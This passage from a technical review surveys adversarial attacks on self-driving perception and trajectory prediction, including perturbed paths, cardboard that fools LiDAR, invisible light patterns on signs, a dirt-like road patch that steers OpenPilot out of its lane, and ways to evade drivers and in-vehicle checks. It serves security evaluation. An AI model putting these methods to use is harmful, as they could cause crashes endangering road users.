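| Up to 0.2 m, one forecast | 86% | 80% | 27% |
| Up to 1 m, every forecast for 3 seconds | 142% | 127% | 22% |

In the first two rows, the attacker has to spoil only one forecast, and the vehicle will make a new one half a second later. In the third row, a single path has to spoil every forecast made over three seconds. An evaluator who wants to know whether the vehicle will brake should give more weight to that row, because the vehicle may replace a single bad forecast before slowing much.

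A black-box search with access only to the predicted paths did about as much damage as a white-box search with full access to the model. On Apolloscape the attacker chooses six positions, or twelve numbers, within narrow limits, so the search space is much smaller than for an image.

Paths computed on one predictor also worked on the others, but how well they worked varied widely. The table gives the target predictor's error as a percentage of the error on the predictor the attacker used to compute the path, averaged over six error measures.

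| Path computed on | Used on FQA | Used on GRIP++ | Used on Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| FQA | 100% | 43% | 17% |
| GRIP++ | 61% | 100% | 16% |
| Trajectron++ | 65% | 40% | 100% |

About 90% of the transferred paths increased the target model's error at least a little. Trajectron++ was the hardest to attack this way, perhaps because it uses inputs that the other two models lack. Without an attack, it was the most accurate model on all three datasets, but FQA made smaller errors under direct attack on two of them, so Trajectron++ was not the most robust overall.

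On the altered paths, the car kept changing its acceleration. A simple detector that flagged any path with a high variance in acceleration caught 88% of the adversarial paths, but it also flagged 27% of ordinary ones, because plenty of people drive unevenly.

In one case, another car drives alongside the self-driving car, and the attacker is allowed to shift the other car's path by up to half a metre for three seconds. The forecast's average deviation towards the self-driving car rises from 0.18 to 1.27 metres, and the predicted path crosses the self-driving car's path. Under the planning logic of Baidu Apollo, an open-source driving system, the self-driving car would try to stop before the crossing point by braking at 12 m/s². That exceeds Apollo's maximum for normal driving and is more than most cars can achieve on a dry road. The average deviation was well below the 1.85-metre threshold,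 so errors below that threshold cannot be assumed harmless.

When the researchers retrained the predictor with randomly altered and smoothed paths, the planned deceleration in this scene fell to 6 m/s². They also reproduced a false lane change in a simulator running the complete Apollo 6.0 system, and the vehicle braked. These hand-picked examples don't show how often such an attack would work.

### How small shifts become impossible accelerations

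A limit on position means little without the time between positions. The following calculation is an illustration and does not come from any of the studies. Suppose the attacker shifts a car's recorded positions by 10 centimetres, alternately forwards and backwards. The acceleration that a program computes from three successive positions is

$$a = \frac{x_{t+1} - 2x_t + x_{t-1}}{\Delta t^2}$$

Shifts of $+0.1$, $-0.1$ and $+0.1$ metres change the numerator by 0.4 metres. If the positions are half a second apart, as in nuScenes, the extra acceleration is $0.4/0.25 = 1.6$ m/s², which is normal in ordinary driving. If they are a tenth of a second apart, it is $0.4/0.01 = 40$ m/s², about four times the acceleration of gravity.

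The same calculation in reverse gives the largest alternating shift that a car could drive. If acceleration is limited to 2 m/s², that shift is 12.5 centimetres when positions are half a second apart and half a centimetre when they are a tenth of a second apart. An evaluator who takes a one-metre limit from a dataset with two positions per second and applies it to one with ten therefore allows the attacker far less realistic motion.

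When positions are widely spaced, the evaluator can't see what the car did between them, so a path that looks smooth at half-second intervals might require a sudden turn of the wheel along the way.

### Limits on acceleration and steering

*AdvDO* (Cao, Xiao and colleagues, 2022) proposed a remedy for both problems. It first reconstructs a dense path that passes through the recorded positions and obeys the limits of a real vehicle, then works out the acceleration and steering that would produce this path. The search changes those controls instead of the positions, and computes each new path by running the controls through a simplified model of a car.

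The simplified car is a kinematic bicycle model, which treats the vehicle as if it had one front and one rear wheel. In the version that Schumann, Hagenus and colleagues (2025) use, a car has a position $(x, y)$, a speed $v$ and a heading $\theta$. In each time step of length $\Delta t$, the speed and heading change first:

$$v' = v + a\,\Delta t \qquad\qquad \theta' = \theta + \kappa v\,\Delta t$$

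The car then moves in a straight line at its new speed and heading:

$$(x', y') = (x, y) + v'\,\Delta t\,(\cos\theta', \sin\theta')$$

A prime marks the value at the end of the step. The attacker controls the acceleration $a$ and the curvature $\kappa$, which is 1 divided by the radius of the turn. Schumann and colleagues set two kinds of limit on them:

- Relative limits, which they credit to *AdvDO*, cap the change from the recorded driving at 2 m/s² in acceleration and 0.05 per metre in curvature.
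- Absolute limits cap the result. Curvature may not exceed 0.2 per metre, a turning radius of 5 metres, and acceleration has to stay between the lowest and highest values in the dataset.

If a driver was gentle in the recording, the relative limits keep the attacked trajectory gentle too. With absolute limits alone, a car that was cruising in the recording could brake as hard as the hardest-braking car in the dataset.

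Cao and colleagues also reran the 2022 attack on nuScenes and found that 9% to 14% of its paths broke a realistic limit on curvature. They then corrected the attack by replacing its limits based on dataset statistics with real vehicle limits and adding a limit on curvature. The table shows ADE in metres for two predictors with maps, Trajectron++ and AgentFormer. Unlike Trajectron++, AgentFormer lets each road user's past directly influence the forecasts for the others. The two versions of *AdvDO* differ in whether they fix the car's state at the start or the end of the altered path.

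| Attack | AgentFormer | Trajectron++ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.83 | 1.88 |
| 2022 attack, original limits | 2.34 | 2.53 |
| 2022 attack, corrected limits | 1.88 | 1.93 |
| *AdvDO*, end of the path fixed | 2.23 | 2.48 |
| *AdvDO*, start of the path fixed | 3.39 | 3.20 |

With the corrected limits, the older attack barely worked because its search was poor. *AdvDO* also broke no curvature limits, yet it raised the error by 70% to 85% when it fixed only the start. The older attack's failure therefore doesn't show that predictors resist every path a car can really drive. One likely reason for the poor search is that a violation of the limits at one moment shrinks the alteration at every other moment too.

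The rerun of the 2022 attack was also much weaker than the original. Zhang and colleagues had raised the error of the version of Trajectron++ that uses a map by 153% on nuScenes, while the rerun with the same kind of limits raised it by 35%. Zhang and colleagues allowed 100 rounds of search and Cao and colleagues allowed 30, which may explain part of the difference. The comparison with *AdvDO* isn't perfectly even either, because *AdvDO* penalises shifts of more than a metre but doesn't forbid them. By several measures of similarity, though, its paths stayed closer to the originals than the older attack's did.

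To test whether the prediction errors affected driving, Cao and colleagues connected the predictor to two planners and ran 150 scenes. A rule-based planner crashed in 26 scenes when it followed a single six-second plan and in 12 when it replanned every half second. A more flexible planner crashed in 10 scenes without replanning and 7 with it, and left the road in 43 and 23 scenes, respectively. Replanning prevented many of the crashes but didn't make the attack harmless. The other cars replayed their recorded paths, so they couldn't get out of the way. The researchers don't report how many crashes happened in the same scenes without an attack, so it is unknown how many more the attack caused.

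Unrealistic attack limits can also weaken a defence. Cao and colleagues trained one copy of AgentFormer on paths from the 2022 attack and another on paths from *AdvDO*, then attacked both with *AdvDO*. The first copy had an ADE of 2.81 metres and the second 2.54. The first copy, which had trained partly on unrealistic paths, also missed more often on ordinary driving.

### The retest on left turns

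Schumann and colleagues repeated the comparison on denser data, with ten positions per second. They used 1,024 left turns by 16 people in a driving simulator. In each, the driver turned across the path of an oncoming self-driving car, either in front of it or behind it. The prediction model, Trajectron++, took 1.2 seconds of the turn as input and forecast the next 1.2 seconds. It made each forecast at about the last moment when the self-driving car could still stop before the junction.

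Each position could move by up to 0.9 metres, a limit calculated as before, with a 3.5-metre lane. The table shows results for the attacks designed to maximise ADE, averaged over all the turns.

| Attack | ADE | Average acceleration | Largest shift of a past position |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.12 m | 0.5 m/s² | – |
| Positions changed freely within the limit | 4.05 m | 53 m/s² | 0.77 m |
| Zhang and colleagues' method | 3.07 m | 49 m/s² | 0.71 m |
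| Acceleration and curvature limited | 1.03 m | 1.7 m/s² | 0.84 m |
| The same, with the future path limited too | 0.25 m | 0.9 m/s² | 0.15 m |

Whatever the attacker's goal, the two methods that change positions needed average accelerations of more than 30 m/s² and turns with a radius of less than 5 centimetres. Nobody could drive such a path, and a simple filter would reject it. With realistic controls, the error fell by about three quarters to 1.03 metres, which is still nine times the error without an attack.

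Zhang and colleagues' method held forward acceleration to 2.6 m/s² on their own nuScenes data. It failed in the retest because it takes its limits from the dataset, and the retest's dataset includes several collisions, whose extreme accelerations loosened the limits. Schumann and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest a limit that ignores the most extreme values. They also point out that they tested one predictor and one traffic situation. The retest is good evidence that limits taken from data can fail badly, but it doesn't show that every error reported in 2022 came from physically impossible motion.

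The ADE of 0.25 metres probably understates the worst case. Targeting FDE under the same limits produced an ADE of 0.58 metres, more than twice as large. Both searches could choose from the same paths, so the one targeting ADE missed a much stronger attack. Running a search with several different goals and keeping the worst result for each measure is an easy way to find such gaps.

Some attacks don't limit the controls during the search. SA-Attack (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2024) starts from shifted positions and then fits a drivable path through them. It uses pure pursuit, which Schumann and colleagues describe as steering constantly towards a point a fixed distance ahead. In *DTP-Attack*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2026) use a decision-based black-box search with no limits on speed or steering. The search looks for the path closest to the original that still fools the predictor. They argue that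 a path close enough to a real one will be realistic without further rules.

They count an attack as a success only if the path also satisfies the vehicle model from SA-Attack, so the count doesn't rely on that argument. Under this rule, they made a car appear to turn, speed up or slow down in 76% to 81% of scenes for predictors without a map, and in 41% for Trajectron++ with one. The shifts were small on average (at most 0.45 by the paper's measure), but a single position could have shifted much more.

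Both datasets have two positions per second, so shifts of this size imply modest accelerations. At ten per second, keeping the shifts this small would do little to ensure a drivable path. Checking feasibility afterwards is still legitimate, since a path that passes is as drivable as one from a search with limits built in, but a failed check doesn't show whether a drivable attack exists nearby.

### Recomputing the true future

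The last row of the left-turn table addresses a mistake in using ADE, separate from the issue of acceleration limits. ADE compares the forecast with the car's recorded future. Once the attacker has altered the car's past, that recorded future no longer matches it, because it continues from the car's original position and speed.

Suppose a recording shows the hatchback at a steady 10 metres per second, with two positions per second. The attacker changes only the latest position, moving it back half a metre. The car now appears to be travelling at 9 metres per second, so a reasonable predictor forecasts 54 metres of travel over the next six seconds, while the recording shows about 60. The evaluator reports a final error of roughly 6 metres, but the forecast would be almost exactly right for a car that had really slowed to 9 metres per second and held that speed.

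Schumann and colleagues describe a worse case, in which a driver alters his approach to a junction so much that he can no longer turn left. The predictor correctly forecasts that he won't turn, but the attack counts as successful because the forecast is compared with the recorded turn.

Zhang and colleagues had partly guarded against this by applying their limits across the join between the altered past and the next three recorded positions. The hatchback in the example would have to speed up from 9 to 11 metres per second in half a second to return to its recorded path. That acceleration, 4 m/s², is outside their limits for nuScenes but within their limits for Apolloscape.

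One of two better solutions is for the search to fix the car's position, speed and heading at the moment of the forecast, so that the car can still follow its recorded future path. *AdvDO* tested this in its fixed-end version, which raised ADE by 22% for AgentFormer and 32% for Trajectron++, far less than the fixed-start version did. Part of the gap may come from recorded futures that no longer fit the altered histories in the fixed-start version. The rest may be a real difference in attack strength, because the latest position strongly influences the forecast and a fixed end prevents the attacker from changing it.

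The other solution, from Schumann and colleagues, is to search for a new future along with the altered past. The new future must continue from the altered past in a way the same simplified car could drive, and must stay within 0.9 metres of the recorded path. The driver therefore still completes his left turn, so a forecast of anything else is a real error.

However, their ADE formula still compares the forecast with the recorded future. The new future may differ from the recorded one in timing, because the limit applies only to the distance from the path. An evaluator who adopts the method should measure errors against the new future. Otherwise, if a car makes the same turn slightly later, the difference in timing will again count as the predictor's mistake.

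### Collisions that the predictor doesn't foresee

A false-negative collision attack needs an altered future by definition, because the recorded cars mostly didn't crash. Schumann and colleagues' search moves the altered future path as close as possible to the oncoming self-driving car. It also keeps the forecasts close to those for the unaltered past, so that the predictor doesn't forecast the new path.

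With limits on acceleration and curvature, 72% of these attacks put the turning car on a collision course, while only about 2% of the predicted paths led to a collision. The forecasts had an ADE of 0.12 metres or less, about the same as without an attack, so an evaluator could not have detected the attacks from ADE alone.

This is the most alarming result in the study, but it may not reveal much about the predictor. The attacks moved the observed past by no more than about 7 centimetres on average, so the predictor saw almost the original turn and forecast almost the original path. The collision came from what the driver did afterwards, and these runs put no limit on how far the new future could depart from the recorded one. In 1.2 seconds, a change of 2 m/s² in acceleration moves a car by

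$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times 2\times 1.2^2 \approx 1.4 \text{ metres}$$

and steering can add to that. At a junction where two cars pass close to each other, this is often enough for a crash. A driver who turned normally and then swerved at the last moment would need no adversarial computation.

The missing comparison is with an attacker who leaves the past trajectory unchanged and only chooses a hostile future, and any test of false-negative attacks should include it. If this attacker also causes a collision in about 70% of turns, the predictor fails only because it can't know his intent, and the remedy is for the planner to leave more room. If he succeeds much less often, the small changes to the past trajectory contribute substantially to the original attack's success.

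In the same test, the false-positive attack raised the share of predicted paths that led to a collision only from 1.5% to about 2%, with or without limits on the future path. The choice of scenario explains some of this, because a forecast of a wider turn can keep the car in its own lane and out of the oncoming one. In the lane-change example from 2022, a modest sideways error was enough to put the two paths on a collision course. An evaluator who tests only one type of junction could therefore misjudge which attack matters.

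### Moving a parked car with cardboard

All of these attacks require someone to drive a computed path to within a few centimetres. In *A First Physical-World Trajectory Prediction Attack via LiDAR-induced Deceptions in Autonomous Driving* (USENIX Security, 2024), Lou, Zhu and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this reliably, and they object that such paths usually assume the victim will arrive at a particular speed. In their own attack, the attacker's car stays parked at the roadside.

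The attacker places a few ordinary objects, such as sheets of cardboard, around or on top of a parked car. The extra LiDAR points change the car's apparent shape, so the victim's detector draws the box around it in slightly the wrong place or at the wrong angle. As the victim approaches, the errors change from frame to frame, and the tracker registers them as movement. The predictor then forecasts that the parked car will pull out.

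The attacker needs a forecast that crosses the victim's path, and a large average displacement error (ADE) doesn't guarantee that. In an early trial with a real test car, Lou and colleagues placed two pieces of cardboard at random. The predictor wrongly forecast that a parked car would move, but in a direction that posed no threat. They then searched exhaustively for better positions and found ones that made the test car brake suddenly, but the same positions no longer worked when it approached at a higher speed.

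To make the attack less sensitive to speed, the researchers looked for the moment when an error has the most effect. They altered one of the predictor's five past states at a time and measured the average distance between the parked car's predicted path and the victim's planned path. This distance was 6.3 metres without an attack. An error in the most recent state reduced it to 2.7 metres for Trajectron++ and 3.9 for AgentFormer, while an error in AgentFormer's oldest state reduced it only to 5.9. The attacker can therefore focus on a single point on the road and choose positions that work there, on average, over a range of approach speeds.

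In tests on 100 nuScenes scenes, the simulated victim drove at 0.5 to 1.5 times its recorded speed. The attack used three small clusters of LiDAR points above the parked car and caused collision rates of up to 63%. It also caused sudden braking, acceleration and lane changes. In the tests with the real car, the attack succeeded more often than random placement or exhaustive search.

The budget for this attack should be the set of errors that real objects can cause in the detector. Limits on acceleration and steering would be wrong because the detected box can move in ways the car can't. If the box around a stationary car jumps by a metre between two frames a tenth of a second apart, the implied acceleration is 100 m/s². Lou and colleagues measured the detector's errors by trying 500 object positions around the car in each scene. The box mostly moved by less than a metre in either direction,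 and its heading errors fell into distinct groups, including one in which the car appeared to face backwards. They then limited their search to errors of these kinds.

The same reasoning applies to other attacks that falsify what the vehicle perceives, such as false feature maps sent from one networked car to another. In each case, the evaluator should measure which errors the attack can cause in the detector's output, then pass those errors through the vehicle's own tracker before they reach the predictor. A tracker that smooths out or rejects impossible jumps may stop some of these attacks, but a test that writes the shifted positions directly into the predictor's input bypasses the tracker.

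## Deciding who must fail to notice the attack

The cardboard that made a parked car seem to pull out was in plain sight, but most passing drivers would probably take it for rubbish. Whether an attack like that is stealthy depends on who is looking and what they can do about it. Papers often claim stealth without testing it. *Towards Benchmarking and Assessing Visual Naturalness of Physical World Adversarial Attacks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 48 physical attacks and found 20 papers that emphasised how natural or stealthy their attack was. Of those, 11 included no experiment to support the claim and only 5 tested it on people.

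A researcher can call a change of a few brightness steps per pixel imperceptible, but almost anything an attacker does to a road scene is perceptible to somebody. The evaluator therefore needs to specify which observer must fail to notice what, and for how long. This specification is called the detectability constraint.

### The observers and their deadlines

| Observer | What could reveal the attack | When noticing it still helps |
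|---|---|---|
| Occupant or safety driver | A strange object ahead, or an odd movement of the car | Until it is too late to brake or steer, usually seconds |
| Passers-by and other drivers | Someone fastening an object, or the object itself | Until the target vehicle arrives |
| Road maintenance crew | A sign or repair that nobody ordered | Until the target vehicle arrives, if an inspection falls before then |
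| Remote operator | Live video, or an alert from the vehicle | While the vehicle can still carry out an instruction |
| The vehicle's own plausibility checks | Disagreement between frames, sensors or the map | Until it is too late to brake or steer |
| Crash investigator | Objects left at the scene and recorded sensor data | Only for assigning blame and preventing a repeat |

The required disguise depends on how long the attack has to last. Suppose each passing driver has a small, independent chance $q$ of noticing a doctored sign and reporting it. The chance that nobody has reported it after $n$ drivers is

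$$(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.5\%$ and 200 drivers an hour, the sign has a 37% chance of going unreported for one hour and a less than 1% chance for five. If an attacker puts it up ten minutes before a particular robotaxi arrives, passers-by are unlikely to report it in time.

Remote operators and investigators usually see the scene through the vehicle's cameras. An attack that people at the roadside can't see may therefore be obvious on an operator's screen or in the recording, provided the recording keeps what the camera captured.

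### From invisible light to a painted car

An evaluator can require an attack to be invisible to people, to be visible but look ordinary, or to be too brief for anyone to act on even if it looks suspicious. The loosest standard of concealment allows the attack to be openly visible.

Invisible attacks exploit differences between eyes and cameras. Some cameras respond to infrared light, which people can't see. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (2026) uses this to attack traffic-sign classifiers with a persistence-of-vision display, in which fast-moving lights draw a picture that the camera records as a whole. According to the paper, earlier infrared attacks were limited to fixed patterns or continuous light and often needed high-power lasers. The display lets the attacker change the picture and choose when to trigger it.

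Other attacks, such as the one in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024), exploit the rolling shutter, which makes a camera record an image row by row. If a camera reads 1,000 rows in 20 milliseconds, a lamp that flashes 500 times a second goes through ten cycles per image. When each row's exposure is very short, the lamp leaves ten pairs of light and dark stripes, each pair 100 rows high. A person sees steady light. The stripes weaken or vanish if the exposure is long compared with the 2-millisecond cycle, so the test needs realistic exposure settings.

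In both cases only the pattern is invisible. A passer-by may still see the lamp or display, and a maintenance crew may remove it.

Ordinary-looking attacks imitate things that belong on a road. *Novel Vulnerability Discoveries, Measurements, and Attack Designs for Safety-Critical Autonomous Systems* (Wang, 2024) describes traffic cones whose altered shapes resemble wear or damage, and a car with a rear screen that resembles a taxi advertisement.

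An attack that looks suspicious can still work if it is too brief for the driver to understand. Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues named the "split-second phantom attack" in *Phantom of the ADAS*, a 2020 study of driver-assistance systems. A phantom is a projected or displayed image that the vehicle treats as a real object. At 20 frames per second, a half-second phantom appears in only ten frames. The driver may not have time to understand it, but a vehicle that waits for more than ten consistent detections before acting will ignore it.

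The last standard requires no concealment. In August 2026, the security researcher Bill Swearingen drove a Toyota Yaris in a garish computer-generated wrap past a Flock surveillance camera at the Def Con hacking conference. The camera recorded the vehicle but failed to classify it as a car, according to Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock’s Cameras Couldn’t Tell*. This single demonstration on a roadside camera is weak evidence about driving systems. The readable signs that misled vision-language models in *CHAI* were just as conspicuous.

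### Stripes that may already be on the road

Some patterns need no disguise because they occur anyway. Stereo cameras estimate distance by finding the same point in two images and measuring how far it shifts between them. If the shift is $d$ pixels, the focal length $f$ pixels and the gap between the cameras $B$ metres, the distance is

$$Z = \frac{fB}{d}$$

With $f = 1000$ and $B = 0.3$, an object 20 metres away shifts by 15 pixels. Stripes that repeat every 10 centimetres on the object repeat every 5 pixels in the image. A shift of 10 or 20 pixels then matches about as well as the true 15, and the object could appear to be 30 or 15 metres away.

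Researchers led by Sara Rampazzi projected a checkerboard-like pattern onto the back of a vehicle (University of Florida, *Simple visual patterns can trick AI-powered vehicles and robots, UF research finds*, 2026). The perception system then judged part of the vehicle to be close enough to trigger a response such as braking. The researchers found this weakness in several sensors, algorithms and AI models. Rampazzi says the problem can also arise naturally, for example from a striped fence.

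The news release gives no failure rates, and the team will present the study in November 2026. According to the release, a small, well-placed pattern can be enough. *DepthVanish* (2025) reports that a patch with a simple repeated pattern produced an estimate of 7.1 metres when the true distance was 7 metres, so repetition alone may not be enough.

A glowing checkerboard on a car would attract attention, but nobody would report a fence. An evaluator who finds that fences cause the error should include them in ordinary safety tests, because the error can happen without an attacker and nobody who sees the fence will remove it.

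### Dirt on a road patch

*Dirty Road Can Attack* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2020; presented at USENIX Security 2021) is the most detailed early attempt to include a human driver in the threat model. It describes an attack on automated lane centring, which steers a car to keep it in the middle of its lane. The researchers tested the attack on OpenPilot, an open-source driver-assistance product, mainly in a version from December 2019. Drivers using such a system must watch the road and be ready to take over, so the attack has to fool the lane detector and succeed before the driver intervenes.

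The attackers pose as road workers and lay an adhesive patch like those used to cover cracks. The patch is the colour of asphalt, with a pattern that looks like dirt or white stains. The search for a pattern may only lighten the base colour in shades of grey, and the result must stay darker than the lane lines. Where the patch covers a line, the attackers reproduce that line exactly. In the main tests, the pattern could cover at most half of the patch's area.

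These limits describe what dirt looks like much better than an Lp norm does. The largest brightness change was about 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1, or 51 steps out of 255, over six times the common budget of 8. The patch was also large, at 5.4 metres wide and 24 to 36 metres long.

It has to be that long because one misread frame hardly moves the car. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering can change, so at about 72 km/h a successful attack on a single frame shifts the car sideways by at most 0.3 millimetres. The attack must therefore work over many frames, and each shift changes what the camera sees next. During the search, a simple model of the car's motion computes the new position after every frame, and a program redraws the road as seen from there.

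The researchers counted an attack as successful if the car left its lane within 2.5 seconds, which they took as the average driver's reaction time to a road hazard. To leave its lane, the car had to move sideways by 0.735 metres on a highway or 0.285 metres on a local road. They simulated 80 attacks, to the left and right, on 40 recorded drives.

| Concealment setting | Attacks that succeeded | Average time to success | People who would take over 2.5 s before success |
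|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 97.5% | 0.90 s | Under 15% |
| Middle | 100% | 0.89 s | Under 15% |
| Weakest | 100% | 0.89 s | Under 20% |

The attack takes 0.9 seconds, much less than the assumed reaction time of 2.5 seconds. A driver who waits until the car swerves will usually react too late, so the main defence is to become suspicious of the patch beforehand. But 2.5 seconds is an average, and a driver with both hands on the wheel may resist an unexpected turn sooner. An evaluator should compare the attack's duration with the range of measured reaction times, including the fastest.

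The take-over figures come from an online survey of 100 drivers, reported in a work-in-progress paper, *WIP* (Sato, Shen and colleagues, 2021). Participants imagined that the car was steering itself and saw still images from 3, 2.5, 2, 1.5 and 1 second before the attack would succeed. For each image, they said whether they would take over to avoid danger. They also judged a patch without the dirt pattern, and nobody told them that the survey was about attacks.

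At the two stronger concealment settings, the take-over rates at 2.5 and 3 seconds were similar to those for the clean patch. Even at the weakest setting, fewer than 25% would have taken over by the last image, just before the attack began to take effect.

The clean patch is a good control because it separates suspicion of the pattern from suspicion of any road repair. With 100 people, though, a measured rate of 15% could reflect a true rate of about 9% to 23%, so the pattern may have an effect that the survey was too small to detect. The team accepted only people who would not take over on the unaltered road, which removed the most cautious drivers. It also acknowledges that online participants may not represent ordinary drivers. Still images can't show how people behave in a moving car.

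The survey covers only the driver. To make the patch easier to lay unnoticed, the researchers divided it into pieces, each of which one or two people could put down in 5 to 10 seconds. The full patch needed 15 pieces. With 8 pieces, the attack succeeded in 93.8% of cases and took 1.28 seconds on average. With 6, it succeeded in 76.3% and took 1.63 seconds. Using fewer pieces lowers the risk that witnesses notice but gives the driver longer to react. The team did not test whether separate pieces look more suspicious.

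The researchers printed a road and patch at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's camera at them. The system output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees left, close to the intended 23.4, and the effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions. In a separate test with a real Toyota Camry, they fed false lane-detection results directly into the software. The car hit cardboard boxes beside its lane in all 10 runs with the attack and in none of the 10 without it. These tests support different steps of the attack, but nobody drove a real car over a full-size patch, so the full attack remains untested on a public road.

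### When nobody is driving

Which observers can intervene depends on the vehicle's level of automation. Shen and colleagues describe the standard scale, in which a Level 2 driver must monitor the system throughout, while a Level 3 driver may stop paying attention but must take over when prompted. A Level 4 vehicle operates without a driver under specified conditions and needs no driver's seat.

At Level 3, the driver's help depends on the vehicle detecting a problem first. If an attack deceives perception without triggering a take-over request, a capable driver may keep looking at a phone. The time until the driver intervenes is the vehicle's detection time plus the driver's response time, and the evaluator should measure both.

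The 2.5-second limit in the road patch study has no purpose in a robotaxi. A patch that pushes the car out of its lane in four seconds would miss that limit but could still cause a crash. The evaluator should replace the limit with the time the vehicle's checks or a remote operator would need to stop the car. Passengers may be asleep or have no way to steer, so the threat model shouldn't count them as safety drivers.

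Removing the driver may also make this attack harder. The road patch paper notes that Level 4 systems rely heavily on detailed maps, which can reveal a false lane. A low-speed shuttle with a good map and several sensors may detect a swerving lane line sooner than a distracted driver would.

### Measuring what people notice

A human study should begin with a task that matches the observer. A safety driver decides whether to take over, a passer-by decides whether to report something, and a maintenance worker decides whether an object belongs where it is. In Wang's survey of altered traffic cones, participants say whether an object is a valid traffic cone and pick the cone with the most unusual shape. The first task is closer to what a driver must decide, but the second is a stricter test because participants know to look for a fault.

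Viewing time and distance also affect whether drivers notice an attack. In the road patch survey, the patch was 7 metres away one second before the attack succeeded. At 45 km/h, it was about 26 metres away 2.5 seconds before the attack succeeded, when most drivers could still act. At highway speed, it would have been about 50 metres away at that point. A study that shows only a close-up therefore tests whether drivers notice something when it is already too late to act.

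The size of the picture on the screen also affects whether people notice the attack. A 20-centimetre sticker seen from 26 metres takes up the same angle as a shape 5.4 millimetres wide on a screen 70 centimetres away. If a wide camera image on a small laptop shows the sticker only 1 millimetre wide, the study will understate how easily people notice it on the road.

Control images reveal how often people raise a false alarm. With $H$ for the share of attack images that viewers flag and $F$ for the share of harmless ones, a common measure of how well they tell the two apart is

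$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

where $z$ converts a share into its position on the standard bell curve. Viewers who flag 60% of attacks and 20% of controls score about 1.1. So do more nervous viewers who flag 80% and 40%. The second group catches more attacks but is no better at recognising them. A score of zero means that viewers can't tell the attack from the controls. The evaluator should report both rates as well as the score, because a nervous driver may still prevent the crash.

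Controls should include ordinary oddities such as faded signs, painted vans and road repairs. If the only control is a spotless road, the test shows whether people notice a change, but not whether they have reason to think it's dangerous. Small samples also leave a lot of doubt. If none of 30 people notices an attack, the true rate of noticing could still be nearly 10%.

In the largest of the studies discussed here, Li and colleagues made 2,688 simulated images of cars with one of five published attacks, harmless paintwork or no change. Each of 126 participants viewed a set of the images for 2.5 seconds each and rated how natural they looked on a scale of 1 to 5. Unaltered cars averaged 3.93, while the most natural-looking attack averaged 2.77. Two attacks whose inventors had claimed a more natural appearance scored lower than that.

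Viewing conditions changed the ratings by up to 35%, and attacks looked more natural from farther away. The ranking of attacks also changed. The UPC attack looked more natural overall than AdvCam, but less natural at 10 metres and from some angles. A claim of concealment should therefore include the distances and angles tested.

These ratings don't show how many people would intervene. A van with ugly advertising might get a low score without alarming anyone. The participants were also students or other people recruited on a campus, with an average age of 22, and they had no driving task while they looked at the simulated cars.

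Researchers often use image-similarity scores because a program can compute them quickly. SSIM compares local brightness, contrast and structure with those of the original image, and LPIPS compares the features a neural network extracts from each image. In Li and colleagues' simulated images, the rank correlation with human ratings was 0.46 for SSIM and 0.11 for LPIPS, where 1 is perfect agreement. On 504 real photographs, SSIM's correlation fell to 0.36 and LPIPS's changed sign. Li and colleagues advise against using either score to measure how natural physical attacks look.

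Their own program reached 0.75 on simulated images after training on human ratings of such images, but only 0.43 on the real photographs. The program may help choose candidates for a human study, but it can't replace one. Similarity scores also compare an image with the original scene, which a passing driver has usually never seen. A road repair changes thousands of pixels and looks normal, while a tiny mark across a speed limit may look like vandalism.

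### Checks inside the vehicle

A vehicle can compare what it perceives with earlier frames, other sensors and a map. Each comparison catches a different kind of attack. A car that appears for two frames and then vanishes fails a check over time. A striped pattern that makes stereo cameras place an object at 15 metres fails a check between sensors if a LiDAR places the object at 20. A lane that suddenly bends off a straight road may fail a map check.

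Shen (2022), in *Security Challenges and Defense Opportunities of Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Systems*, uses camera-based lane detection to check the position that a vehicle computes from its other sensors. The check adds up disagreements over time. In a simple version, with $r_t$ for the size of the disagreement at step $t$,

$$c_t = \max(0,\ c_{t-1} + r_t - k)$$

and the vehicle raises an alarm when $c_t$ exceeds a threshold $h$. The allowance $k$ absorbs ordinary errors. With $k = 0.2$ metres and $h = 1$, a steady disagreement of 0.3 metres triggers the alarm at the eleventh step, or after about a second at ten steps per second. A steady disagreement of 0.2 metres never does.

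Lowering the threshold catches more attacks but causes more false alarms. Shen reports this trade-off with ROC curves, which plot the share of attacks a detector catches against the share of harmless cases it flags. Evaluators should report these curves for any machine observer, because a detection rate alone is misleading. For example, the trajectory detector that caught 88% of attacks also flagged 27% of ordinary paths.

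Tests should also report the false-alarm rate per hour of driving. A check that runs ten times a second and wrongly raises an alarm 0.1% of the time will produce about 36 false alarms an hour. A vehicle that braked at each one would be dangerous, so its designer may raise the alarm threshold until the check misses the attack too. Map checks have the same problem, because lane markings can differ from the map for harmless reasons, such as new paint.

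Checks are also less useful when they depend on the module under attack. In the Camry test, the lane departure warning did not sound because it used the same false lane lines as the steering. The forward collision warning sounded in 5 of the 10 runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact, and automatic emergency braking never intervened. Counting these as three independent checks would have greatly overstated the protection.

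Noticing an attack doesn't always defeat it, as when traffic cones stranded robotaxis. The detectability constraint applies only if the observer's response would prevent the harm. An attacker who knows the check and its threshold can also design an attack that evades the check.

### An attacker who does not mind being seen

Testers have good reason to drop altogether the requirement that people not notice the attack. An attacker who needs only one crash may not care who finds the poster afterwards, and an unmanned projector can be hard to trace. People may also see an attack without recognising it as one. A driver might notice the wrapped Yaris but not suspect that its pattern was meant to defeat a detector.

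*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2023), a survey of physical attacks, gives the usual reason for requiring attacks to be inconspicuous: a conspicuous change would alert the victim and make the attack fail. This is plausible for an altered sign that stays up for a week, since someone will probably take it down. It is less plausible for a projection that appears as the car arrives. The argument also depends on the victim watching, understanding the danger and being able to intervene.

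The road patch results can be used to estimate roughly how often the attack would succeed against an attentive driver. If everyone who said they would take over at 2.5 seconds did so in time, and nobody else did, the attack would still succeed against at least 83% of drivers at the strongest concealment setting ($0.975 \times 0.85$) and at least 80% at the weakest. These figures are illustrative because they assume that the survey predicts behaviour and that the two rates are independent. Better camouflage seems to have helped the attacker little against the driver, although it could matter much more against a maintenance crew inspecting the road on foot.

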